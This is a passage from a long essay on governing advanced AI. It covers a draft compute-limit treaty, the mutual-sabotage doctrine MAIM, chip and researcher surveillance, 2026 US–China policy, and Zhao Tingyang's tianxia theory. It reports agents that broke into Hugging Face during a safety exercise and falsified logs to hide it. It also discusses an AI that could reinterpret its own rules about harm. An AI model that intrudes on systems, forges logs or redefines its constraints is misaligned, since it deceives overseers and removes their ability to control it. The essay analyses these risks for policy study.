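The treaty's upper limit on training is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could go on using these models, but the treaty would forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

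To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic half of their top speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Somebody with an unregistered cluster of that size could train a small model, using 10²² FLOP, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of a forbidden one.

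Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that such factories need. Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors could monitor their use with cameras and power measurements, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also connect the chips with slow cables to hinder training, which with current methods needs much more communication between chips than inference does.

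An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the arrangement. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

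These rules protect the two founders rather well. Inspecting an undeclared site requires the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Each founder would still have its own spies and satellites, and the draft forbids interference with them. But a third country that suspected either founder of cheating would need that founder's consent to have an undeclared site there inspected.

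Penalties begin with trade sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member does not need a vote beforehand, but it must have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, publish its reasons, and stop when the threat has gone. The Council reviews the action afterwards and acts by consensus, so a ruling against an American strike would apparently need American agreement.

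Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips and could face the same attacks, despite never agreeing to the rules. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it later. The right to leave would therefore be of limited use to most countries. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, an even stricter option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips.

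The treaty has no end date. Members might relax it once researchers had spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or if there were a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, much like the 2023 laboratory. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, this justifies the treaty only in comparison with an unregulated race, and gives little reason to let two governments hold these powers without a stronger check from everyone else.

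### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rival states can restrain one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, the others would sabotage the project.

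The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. They might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which is hard to tell from bad luck because training often goes wrong anyway. If that failed, the rival could expect open cyberattacks on power or cooling, then missiles aimed at the data centre, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily escape by putting its computers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

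Each state judges for itself which projects are intolerable, so no one has to set a limit in FLOP. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect sabotage if *any* capable rival finds the risk unacceptable. In effect, the most worried country with good hackers or long-range missiles would decide, and countries with neither would have no say. The great powers would also keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states through licences, inspections and built-in location checks that shut chips down in the wrong country.

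Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or force would be "toothless". MIRI's later draft treaty includes both verification and force. Its Protective Actions are much the same as the upper steps of MAIM, but with written conditions. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether states would sign such a treaty and whether they would behave better with one.

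Deterrence has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a state would gain *G* from winning the race and lose *C* if rivals wrecked its project, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the state gains by going ahead if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*, so to deter it, *p* must be above *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is 100 times *C*, sabotage has to work about 99 per cent of the time. Rivals can raise *C* by threatening more than the data centre, but that makes a war more likely. Deterrence also works better if leaders fear losing control of the AI, because that lowers *G*.

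*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but doubts that it could halt AI permanently rather than slow it. It warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope that the fear of sabotage will push states towards inspections and perhaps joint off-switches. Such measures would move the world some way towards the treaty that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

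| | MAGIC laboratory | MIRI's draft treaty | Mutual sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member states, with no voting rule yet | The United States and China, each with a veto | Each state able to sabotage its rivals |
| What they watch | Large training runs, AI chips and the laboratory's staff | Chips, chip factories, data centres, training code and AI researchers | Rival projects and the people on them, plus chip sales |
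| Penalty for a breach | Loss of chip supplies, and prison for staff who leak | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Secret sabotage, then open attacks |
| Who is left out | Non-members, and private developers of advanced AI | Non-members get no chips, and members outside the Council get no vote | Pariah states and terrorists get no chips, and weaker states get no say |
| How it can end | No exit clause or end date | Council agrees that AI is safe enough; members may leave if they give up large chip clusters | Stalemate gives way to verification, or fails when a project survives sabotage |

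### Watching chips and watching people

Chips are easy to monitor because they are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, sell and plug in. An inspector can count the chips in a warehouse without learning the owner's religion or politics. Compute monitoring is also designed mainly for companies and governments, Bostrom's Type-2a danger, where the people to stop are few, rich and conspicuous. It would need to find a lone fanatic only if that person could afford the hardware.

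That could change, because programmers keep finding ways to train the same quality of model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP required falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. The clusters that inspectors have to find would shrink just as fast. In roughly two and a half years, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip, which costs about $30,000, and later the limit would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

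The proposal would therefore stop research that makes training cheaper. This has the same purpose as counting chips but is a very different kind of control, because it means monitoring people. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. The technical body could also change what counts as prohibited, subject to the Council's veto.

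This would still involve far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, fewer than one in a million of the world's population, and that perhaps only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If officials felt they had to include everyone with a basic technical knowledge of AI, the number could reach tens of millions. Scher and colleagues are betting that close attention to a few thousand specialists now will make it unnecessary to monitor everyone's computers later. The plan would fail if a small group found a quite different way to build AI with ordinary hardware, and they admit that such a group might escape notice.

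MAIM would also involve personal surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states collect information on the professional activities of AI scientists, and they mention breaking into company messaging and iPhones. Unlike monitoring under a treaty, this surveillance would be hidden from the scientists.

Inference is the other weak point, because a cap on new training would do nothing about models that already exist. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously need controls on their use, but warned that once more dangerous models had been trained, governments would have to monitor how people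 used them. AI companies already check some users' requests for signs of a biological weapon. An authority that did this everywhere would be reading people's conversations, which would largely erase the distinction between monitoring chips and monitoring people.

### Which of these would be a singleton?

Bostrom says a singleton must be able to secure its supremacy and effectively control its domain. None of the three designs would start with both powers.

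MAGIC would control one technology but have no army, and its members could cut off its money or chips. It could still become a singleton if it built a superintelligence that obeyed its managers, who might then gain enough military and economic power to ignore the governments that had set up the laboratory. A proposal to keep superintelligence out of private hands therefore needs a particularly good account of who controls the laboratory, but Hausenloy and colleagues leave this unspecified.

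MIRI's treaty would give the United States and China something close to Bostrom's powers over AI, as long as they agreed. Together they could deny chips to any other country and attack it if it tried to make its own. They could not do this to each other without risking a war, and either could stop the Council from acting. They would therefore be two top-level agencies with a shared policy, not a single one. The treaty also leaves taxes and borders alone and explicitly forbids annexation. Mutual off-switches would make it harder for either country to break away from the shared AI policy, but would not settle which had final authority over anything else.

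MAIM is meant to prevent a singleton by stopping any one state from gaining an unchallengeable lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach a "Multipolar Strategy". It would leave the world in Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition, though the threat of sabotage might make one arms race less attractive. Whether this is an advantage over central control depends on which failure seems worse: one project may escape control or conquer the rest if deterrence breaks down, while there may be nobody left who can sabotage a central authority that goes bad.

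### How far had practice come by November 2026?

Companies and governments were then still far from any of these designs, although the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents had changed the discussion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, summarized his three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

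On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it describes four layers of control:

- the company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems;
- an internal team checks that the monitoring works;
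- an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again;
- an independent committee of the board reads the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Mondaq notes that it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the auditors to apply. It partly achieves Amodei's first step, since outsiders would examine the companies' controls, but the companies promised only to meet about safety standards, not to agree on a slower pace. The four layers also don't include chip tracking, although Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, signed the accord.

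Some critics think even this favours the signatories. *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter from AI Central, argues that the big companies already do most of what they promised, and that a law based on the accord would mainly burden smaller rivals. The accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering it. Outside audits could still be useful even if the signatories are self-interested, but self-interest is a reason to be careful about letting six companies write the rules for their potential competitors.

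The American government has also begun to examine its existing laws. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around the beginning of February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) placed the force's first meeting in the last week of October. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the force and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is separately investigating several AI companies and has warned them not to use safety as a pretext for keeping out competitors.

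The main development between governments was a dialogue between the United States and China. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. A Chinese spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

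In November, Bessent said that the dialogue had been established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could eventually help inspectors under a treaty, because both sides would need to trust the tests. But comparing methods does not give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

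The incident channel is closer to what MAIM needs. If a Chinese power station failed because an American AI agent had escaped from a test, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

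## What kind of world institution does tianxia theory describe?

Scher and colleagues specify how many AI chips a country could keep undeclared, and how many days it would have to declare the rest. Zhao gives that sort of detail only for the Zhou system, which ended more than 2,200 years ago. His 2009 paper describes six of its features, down to the number of divisions in each army. He thinks the system is too old to copy but wants to renew some of its principles. It is easier to see what those principles involve in the Zhou system, which had a king and an army.

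### The Zhou constitution

Zhao describes the Zhou order as a monarchy with some aristocratic elements. A king, the Son of Heaven, headed a world government surrounded by sub-states, whose number depended on how many different cultures, nations and landscapes there were. Any nation could join the system, or associate itself with it, if it was at peace with the nations already inside.

The world government had these powers and duties:

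- it ran the universal institutions and laws, kept world order, and was responsible for the world's common wellbeing, justice and peace;
- it arbitrated conflicts between sub-states;
- it controlled shared resources such as rivers, lakes and minerals;
- it examined whether each sub-state was politically legitimate, and recognized those that were;
- it supervised social and political conditions in the sub-states;
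- it led punitive expeditions against any sub-state that broke universal law or order.

Sub-states managed their own economies and kept their own customs and values. In return for recognition, they had to contribute to the common wealth in proportion to their production and natural resources, and help with disasters and water control. Their people could move to any other state and work there.

These are large powers for a system that Zhao presents as favouring local independence. "Social and political conditions" could cover nearly everything a government does. His 2006 paper describes a milder centre, which recognized sub-states and interfered only if one of them declared war on another member. That centre would not have acted against a ruler who starved his own people but left his neighbours alone, whereas the 2009 version could monitor him and send an army if he was breaking universal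 law. Zhao doesn't explain the difference.

Free movement gave people some protection that did not depend on the king's goodwill. Zarrow notes in his summary of Zhao's later book that ministers who had lost favour could move between vassal states without anyone thinking they had gone abroad. A bad ruler could therefore lose talented people to a better one. But universal law applied in every sub-state, so nobody could escape bad rule from the centre by moving.

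### Six divisions against three

The remaining feature is a balance of force. The king directly ruled a territory called King-land, about twice the size of a large sub-state and four times the size of a medium one. For every six divisions in his army, a large sub-state had three, a medium one had two and a small one had one.

The king could therefore outnumber any single sub-state by at least two to one. But two large sub-states together could match him, as could three medium ones, six small ones, or one of each size. Medium sub-states had a quarter of the king's land but a third of his divisions. Zhao concludes that a dominating superpower was nearly impossible, and that the threat of revolution kept the world government from becoming oppressive.

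This check would put a king who mistreated every sub-state at once in serious trouble, but it might not stop one who mistreated small states one at a time. A small sub-state has one division against the king's six, so it needs allies, and each possible ally would prefer somebody else to rebel first. With two large allies the rebels would have seven divisions and might win, but with only one they would have four and probably lose. If the king also rewarded the other states for staying out, he might be quite safe.

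Two large sub-states strong enough to remove a tyrant are also strong enough to remove a good king and take his place. Zhao admits that something like this happened. He says the centre, whose power the founders had limited for the benefit of the sub-states, could not cope with the ambitions of the strongest ones, and that the system declined because it was "too good to exist". The design also did nothing to keep the ratios fixed, so a large sub-state that conquered another large one would have as many divisions as the king. In his later book, according to Zarrow, Zhao adds economic causes: the court gave out more than it received in tribute, it ran out of land to distribute, and its vassals enriched themselves.

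*Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, contains extracts in Chinese from a November 2019 discussion of that book between Zhao and philosophers in Berlin. Zhao told them that the first Qin emperor originally wanted to restore the tianxia system, but that his minister Li Si changed his mind by pointing out that a centralized state, though smaller than all under heaven, would give him more real power and prevent the vassals from breaking away again.

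Li Si's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to revive the system, because strengthening the centre against its sub-states would also make a tyrant harder to remove. If the centre had twelve divisions, two ambitious sub-states could no longer overthrow it, but four large ones would have to unite just to match a tyrant. Bostrom accepts the risk of an entrenched tyrant when he requires a singleton to be able to defeat every threat to its supremacy. The Zhou accepted the risk of a centre that its vassals could overthrow, and the strongest vassals eventually destroyed the system.

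### Losing the mandate of heaven

The sub-states' ability to remove a king depended on the balance of force, but their right to do so depended on the mandate of heaven. The Shang had claimed that heavenly power belonged only to their own clan. The Zhou replaced this claim with the doctrine that heaven cares for everybody and gives the right to rule to those with the virtue to govern well. This doctrine also justified the Zhou's own rebellion against the Shang.

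In his 2006 paper, Zhao says the legitimacy of all-under-heaven is absolute but the legitimacy of any particular Son of Heaven is not. Anybody may claim the mandate of heaven, but he has to show that the people support him, a test Zhao takes from the Confucian philosopher Mencius. A new ruler must rescue people from a terrible situation, and most of them must welcome him. After that he must keep the kind of order most of them want. If he loses their support, another group may start a revolution, a term that in Chinese means rewriting the mandate of heaven.

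The mandate is open to any nation. Zhao's examples are the Mongols and the Manchus, who both conquered China and adopted the theory of tianxia to justify their rule. The theory could also justify an invasion. Before declaring war on the Ming dynasty, the Manchu king wrote to the Ming emperor that nothing in the world was his private property, and that all-under-heaven would pass to someone of greater virtue.

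Zhao names no court or vote to decide whether the people have turned against their ruler. He thinks a careful and sincere observer can tell from social trends, especially from whom people freely choose to follow. He considers this better evidence than an election, which money and the media can distort. But people also follow rulers out of fear. In practice the mandate would usually go to whoever won the war, since a defeated rebel would struggle to show that he had heaven's support. The doctrine still let people say that a living king had forfeited his position, which the Shang's claim to own heaven's favour had not allowed.

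### The modern version

In a 2024 interview with the Russian journal *Vestnik RUDN*, Zhao said that historical ideas of tianxia did not interest him. He explained that his own version replaces the hierarchy and single command of the ancient one with a network that has no single centre. His version therefore has no king, and presumably none of the king's six divisions.

It is harder to say what replaces them. In an exchange with the French philosopher Régis Debray, published in *Tianxia*, Zhao wrote that "the system itself is king". He compared it to Switzerland, where the presidency rotates and has so little power that some citizens cannot name the president. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because Switzerland still has an effective state, with a federal army, a supreme court and federal laws that override those of the cantons. Debray asked what language a tianxia constitution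 would be written in, which court would enforce it, who would choose the judges and where the capital would be. He also doubted that any federation could form without a dominant power to create it, and suspected that in this case the power would be China.

Zhao's main constitutional idea, a world sovereignty over questions that affect all humanity, could cover many issues. Asked to sum up the theory in an interview with the sociologist Hanafi (2024), *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, Zhao said he hoped a new tianxia would solve problems such as technological risks, financial crises, climate change and pandemics. In *Debating China's Future*, he also proposed "world control over common spaces and resources", and mentioned energy, food, water and weapons of mass destruction as things that nations fight over. In the 2024 interview he added a single currency, a single world tax rate and substantial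 changes to the political systems of individual states.

A world authority over even half of this list would be very powerful. Almost everything a large country does affects the rest of humanity a little, including burning coal, setting interest rates and training engineers. Whoever decided which matters belonged to world sovereignty would therefore decide how much national sovereignty was left. Zhao would let expert committees reject what voters choose, but he doesn't say who would settle disputes about jurisdiction.

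His descriptions of the centre are also hard to reconcile. In 2009 he argued that international conflict persists because there is no supreme political authority, citing the ancient philosopher Mozi, who held that political order has to come down from the highest level to the lower ones. A network with no single centre could still have a supreme authority if every member obeyed the same constitution. The network would then need a way to deal with a member that stopped obeying, which was the purpose of the punitive expeditions.

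### Why not strengthen the United Nations?

Giving the United Nations more power would not resolve Zhao's complaint about delegates who only bargain, because its members would still be nation-states. He distinguishes "internationality", which concerns relations between states, from "worldness", which starts from the interests of the world as a whole. He thinks an organization built on internationality can at best find a compromise between national interests.

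Zhao has little faith in dialogue as a remedy. He grants that it has reduced the number of wars but thinks it has not reduced the number of conflicts, because people can understand what others want without accepting it. Two governments can understand each other's claims to an island and both still want it. He admires the European Union as an invention but is no more hopeful about it, because he sees it as a company of states that has difficulty putting the common European interest first, and as a larger competitor against the rest of the world.

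Zhao also uses a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that international democracy cannot always reach a justified choice. According to the theorem, if voters rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. But the theorem covers every method of turning individual rankings into a collective one, so it would also apply to a tianxia institution meant to satisfy the hearts of all peoples.

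Zhao argues convincingly that delegates who represent states will put those states first. But he keeps the states, and Zarrow observes that Zhao seems to regard them as the main agents of the change he wants. French and Chinese delegates would therefore need a reason to behave differently in a tianxia assembly than they do at the United Nations. Zhao answers that they would have to reason differently about their own interests.

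### No outside

Zhao bases the new system on three "constitutional concepts": the internalization of the world, relational rationality and Confucian improvement. Internalization is his modern name for the principle of "no outside", which he illustrates with an old story. A man from the state of Jing lost his bow and did not look for it, saying that another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought he should have left out Jing and said that one man lost a bow and another man found it. Laozi, the founder of Taoism, thought he should have left out the word "man" as well.

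Under this principle, no people is foreign or a natural enemy. Including all nations in a shared system also has a practical purpose. Zhao wants to leave no outsiders to bear what economists call negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a decision, such as smoke that drifts across a border. Inclusion would not remove the smoke, but the people who breathe it would belong to the same political system as the people who produce it.

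He is less clear about whether a people may refuse to be included. The Zhou system was open to nations that wanted to join, and it was stable partly because joining brought more benefits than staying out. Asian Review of Books reports that he thinks a true tianxia can only arise organically, not through force. But tianxia is supposed to have no outside, and world sovereignty is supposed to cover whatever affects everybody. If a country stayed out and kept a laboratory that endangered the rest, the members would have to tolerate the danger or coerce a people that had never agreed to join.

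Chinese history is discouraging on this point. Zhao argues that the old distinction between civilized people and barbarians did not mark a border, because the barbarian tribes also lived within the known world and had dealings with the centre. Zarrow replies that the boundary was real even though it shifted. Koreans and Vietnamese worked hard to keep theirs, and he doubts that the Dzungars, whose territory the Qing dynasty took over, ever regarded the Qing emperor as the bearer of tianxia. An empire that declares nobody an outsider can also treat resistance as an internal dispute.

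### Relational rationality

Someone who follows relational rationality puts reducing mutual hostility ahead of maximizing their own exclusive interest. Suppose a country can gain 10 by threatening its neighbour, or 6 by making a deal that leaves both content. A self-interested country that looks no further ahead would make the threat, but one that follows relational rationality would make the deal, because it compares the hostility each option creates before it compares the gains.

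Zhao, in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, defends this with what he calls an imitation test. Selfish players watch one another and copy whatever works, so no trick gives anyone an advantage for long. In the end they all know the same tricks and are, as he puts it, equally smart or equally stupid. A strategy is irrational if it defeats itself once everyone has copied it. Threats fail the test because they bring retaliation, while a strategy that puts coexistence first still benefits players when others adopt it.

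He claims that such a strategy is evolutionarily stable, which in game theory means roughly that a few players who try something else cannot displace it. Zhao's test does not prove this. Suppose two countries get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both are hostile, while a hostile country gets 5 against a cooperative one, which gets nothing. Hostility fails the test because if both countries adopt it, each gets 1 instead of 3. But the first country to turn hostile still gets 5 until the other copies it. If they meet often and can retaliate, its later losses may well outweigh that gain. If the other country can't copy it, perhaps because it has lost a war or fallen far behind in technology, the hostile country keeps getting 5.

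The test is therefore a good guide for countries of roughly equal strength, but it gives a country that expects to win permanently much less reason for restraint. The proposals for controlling AI are largely meant to prevent a country or company from getting into that position.

In Berlin, the philosopher Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel also asked Zhao what relational rationality could do that ordinary self-interest could not. He cited the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier, who had argued that a selfish person does best to accept some limits, because otherwise nobody will trust him enough to cooperate. Zhao replied with deliberately absurd arithmetic. Self-interest can lead to a fair division (1 + 1 = 2), mutual damage (1 − 1 = 0) or a winner who takes everything (2 + 0 = 2). Relational rationality aims for 1 + 1 = 3, because people who fully trust one another devote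 almost nothing to guarding against each other and gain opportunities they would not have alone. He remembered Chinese villages in which neighbours helped build one another's houses and took turns bringing in the harvest, without counting who had gained more.

This is attractive, but a sensible egoist would also prefer 3 to 2. The villagers could trust one another because they would be neighbours for life and would remember anybody who stayed home during the harvest.

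Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden asked what would make the cooperation last. She suggested that it might need a central power to punish rule-breakers, rely on altruism, or arise on its own. Zhao said that there would never be enough altruists, and that stable rules come from long-established custom or a strong authority. He distrusted political authority because it could become a dictatorship. He hoped for a world constitution that gave knowledge more weight than opinion, but had no practical strategy beyond that.

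### Confucian improvement

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Zhao thinks this standard is too weak, because one party can take the whole gain. He bases his alternative on Confucius's saying that a person who wants to be established should help others to be established too. A change is a Confucian improvement for one party if and only if it is an improvement for all the others.

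An example with two parties, A and B, illustrates the difference. The hypothetical figures below show how much each would gain or lose compared with the present.

| Change | A | B | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain equally | +2 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only A gains | +2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| A gains at B's expense | +5 | −1 | No | No |
| A gains far more than B | +10 | +1 | Yes | Yes |

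If *d* is a party's gain, a Pareto improvement requires *d* ≥ 0 for everybody and *d* > 0 for somebody, while Zhao requires *d* > 0 for everybody. Economists already use the stricter condition to define weak Pareto efficiency. Zhao's contribution is to make it a constitutional principle.

The stricter condition gives each party something close to a veto. Pareto's rule lets B object to a change only if B loses, while Zhao's also lets B object if it gains nothing, so A has a reason to share. In the third row, A could give B 2 units, leaving A with 3 and B with 1, and the change would pass. Zhao prefers his standard to Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, another standard economists use, which would accept the third row as it stands because A *could* compensate B, even if A never does.

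Requiring every country to gain from a proposal protects them all, but it also makes proposals hard to pass. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of gaining, the chance that all of them would gain would be about 14 per cent. Negotiators could improve the odds by combining proposals into a package with something for everybody, but the last country to agree could then demand large concessions.

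B still lacks a full veto, because Zhao's rule depends on whether B gains, not whether B agrees. Zhao distinguishes what people want from what is good for them, citing a teacher whose pupils may not want to learn what they need to know. If B's government says a treaty is worthless to it, and the world institution's experts put the benefit at +1, B can block the treaty only if the rule uses B's own estimate. Müller asked Zhao what baseline he would use to define an advantage. Zhao replied that nobody can exist without coexisting with others, which may be true but does not supply a baseline.

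The standard also permits some very unequal bargains, such as the one in the last row of the table. Pfannkuche objected that even slavery leaves room for Pareto improvements. A better harvest might benefit both the owner and the slave, which would also make it a Confucian improvement. Zhao conceded that his standard could not produce a perfectly just society, and claimed only that it was better than the alternatives.

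The standard of Confucian improvement also fits badly with the powers of the Zhou king. A punitive expedition makes its target worse off, so on its own it cannot be a Confucian improvement. Zhao might reply that everyone, including the culprit, benefits from enforced laws. That is reasonable, but it applies the standard to the legal system as a whole. A country that had accepted the system could then no longer use the standard to block a particular decision that hurt it, so B would lose most of its veto. If the standard applied to each decision separately, the world institution could not punish anyone.

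### How would anyone get there?

Zarrow complains that Zhao says "virtually nothing" about how to reach a tianxia system and little about what it would look like. Zarrow finds nothing in the book about the economy such a world would need, and surprisingly little about capitalism. Zhao seems to rely on a change of consciousness, helped by globalization and technologies that no single country can monopolize, yet he spends more pages on how those forces might produce a world autocracy. Zarrow compares him with Kang Youwei, a reformer who designed a world without nations around 1900, and thinks both visions are utopian, although Zhao denies that his is.

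Zhao replies in part that he never offered a plan. In 2024 he called tianxia a political concept for the future, said that the conditions for it did not yet exist, and thought that it would have to wait for advances in artificial intelligence and for efficient energy sources such as nuclear fusion. The theory is therefore not a policy that a government could adopt now.

He comes closest to describing a route when he explains how China grew. He compares early China to a whirlpool. Neighbouring peoples competed for the Central Plain around the Yellow River, and in doing so adopted its writing, texts and ideas about legitimate rule, until they became part of China. According to the Asian Review of Books, he implies that a world community could form in a similar way once people shared a common history. However, this process took thousands of years and involved a great deal of fighting over the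 Central Plain.

### Does the history matter?

Several scholars think Zhao idealizes the Zhou. Sun Xiangchen of Fudan University pointed out in Berlin that clear records begin only when the dynasty was already in decline and its vassals were fighting countless wars. The earlier period, when the system may have worked, lasted about 275 years, and too little evidence survives to reconstruct it. Sun notes that the Roman Empire lasted longer, and he regards tianxia as an ideal that nobody ever achieved. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel complained that Zhao smooths over the disagreements between ancient Chinese schools, so that they all seem to support one worldview. Zarrow adds that Zhao is inconsistent, because he says the system ended in 221 BC but still describes later Chinese institutions in terms of tianxia.

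Zhao conceded part of this long before Zarrow's review. In a 2008 paper in Chinese, he wrote that after the Qin and Han dynasties the idea lost its connection with political practice and declined into a moral and political symbol. In Berlin he defended the ancient texts as the only source for the period, and argued that the Zhou model lasted eight centuries even though the kings really ruled for only 275 years. But he also said that the true history of the Zhou was not very important to his theory, because he had invented the theory himself and taken only the concept from the Zhou.

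This is a good defence of his principles, since Confucian improvement would be no worse a standard if the Duke of Zhou, whom he credits with the system, had been a tyrant. But it does not help him when he uses history as evidence, as he did in 2006 when he contrasted the long periods of peace under tianxia with the United Nations' inability to handle conflicts. His accounts of the Zhou also differ. In 2009 he described the tribes under the dynasty as differing in culture and even ethnicity, which would make its success quite relevant to the modern world. In his essay on global chaos, he writes that the Zhou peace held in a region that was "mostly culturally homogenous", and that a modern tianxia would have to go a big step further.

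## What does Zhao Tingyang say about superintelligence?

The most definite task that Zhao gives a tianxia system is to control artificial intelligence. He made the case in a 2018 essay, which Ding summarized for English readers. It separates four near-term worries from a distant one:

- a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the well-known trolley problem;
- unemployment, where he argues that Marx failed to predict high technology;
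- the alienation of people from one another;
- AI weapons.

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills one. Self-driving cars raise a different problem because a manufacturer has to choose a rule in advance for every car it sells, and customers may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them. Marx expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism, and they had some power to do so because factories needed them. Workers replaced by machines could not usefully strike.

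None of these dangers requires a machine cleverer than people. Superintelligence is a more distant worry, but Zhao regards it as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. This sets him somewhat apart from his Chinese colleagues. Song (2021) collected nine philosophers' reflections on AI in *Intelligence and Wisdom* and found much less panic in China than in the West. Many Chinese philosophers doubted that machines would surpass human intelligence. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism also do not place humanity above everything else in the universe, and people who have always lived alongside other beings might learn to live with more capable ones. Zhao's chapter in the book is called "The Uncertain Gamble of Infinite Technological Progress", which would also describe Bostrom's urn.

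### Must a dangerous machine be conscious?

In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argued that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness, not its capacity. An AI that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake that system with new rules. It would be even more dangerous if it invented its own language that could do everything human language can.

Language matters to this argument because people can use it to discuss and change the rules they live by. Suppose a machine has a rule against harming people. If it can only apply the rule, it has to accept its makers' definition of "harm". With a full language, it could ask what harm is, decide that its makers had misunderstood it, and substitute a definition that allowed whatever it wanted to do. Zhou reports that Zhao also says in his 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, that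 a machine with such a language could reinterpret and rebuild every program. Language models have since learned to write programs and discuss their own instructions, though in human languages.

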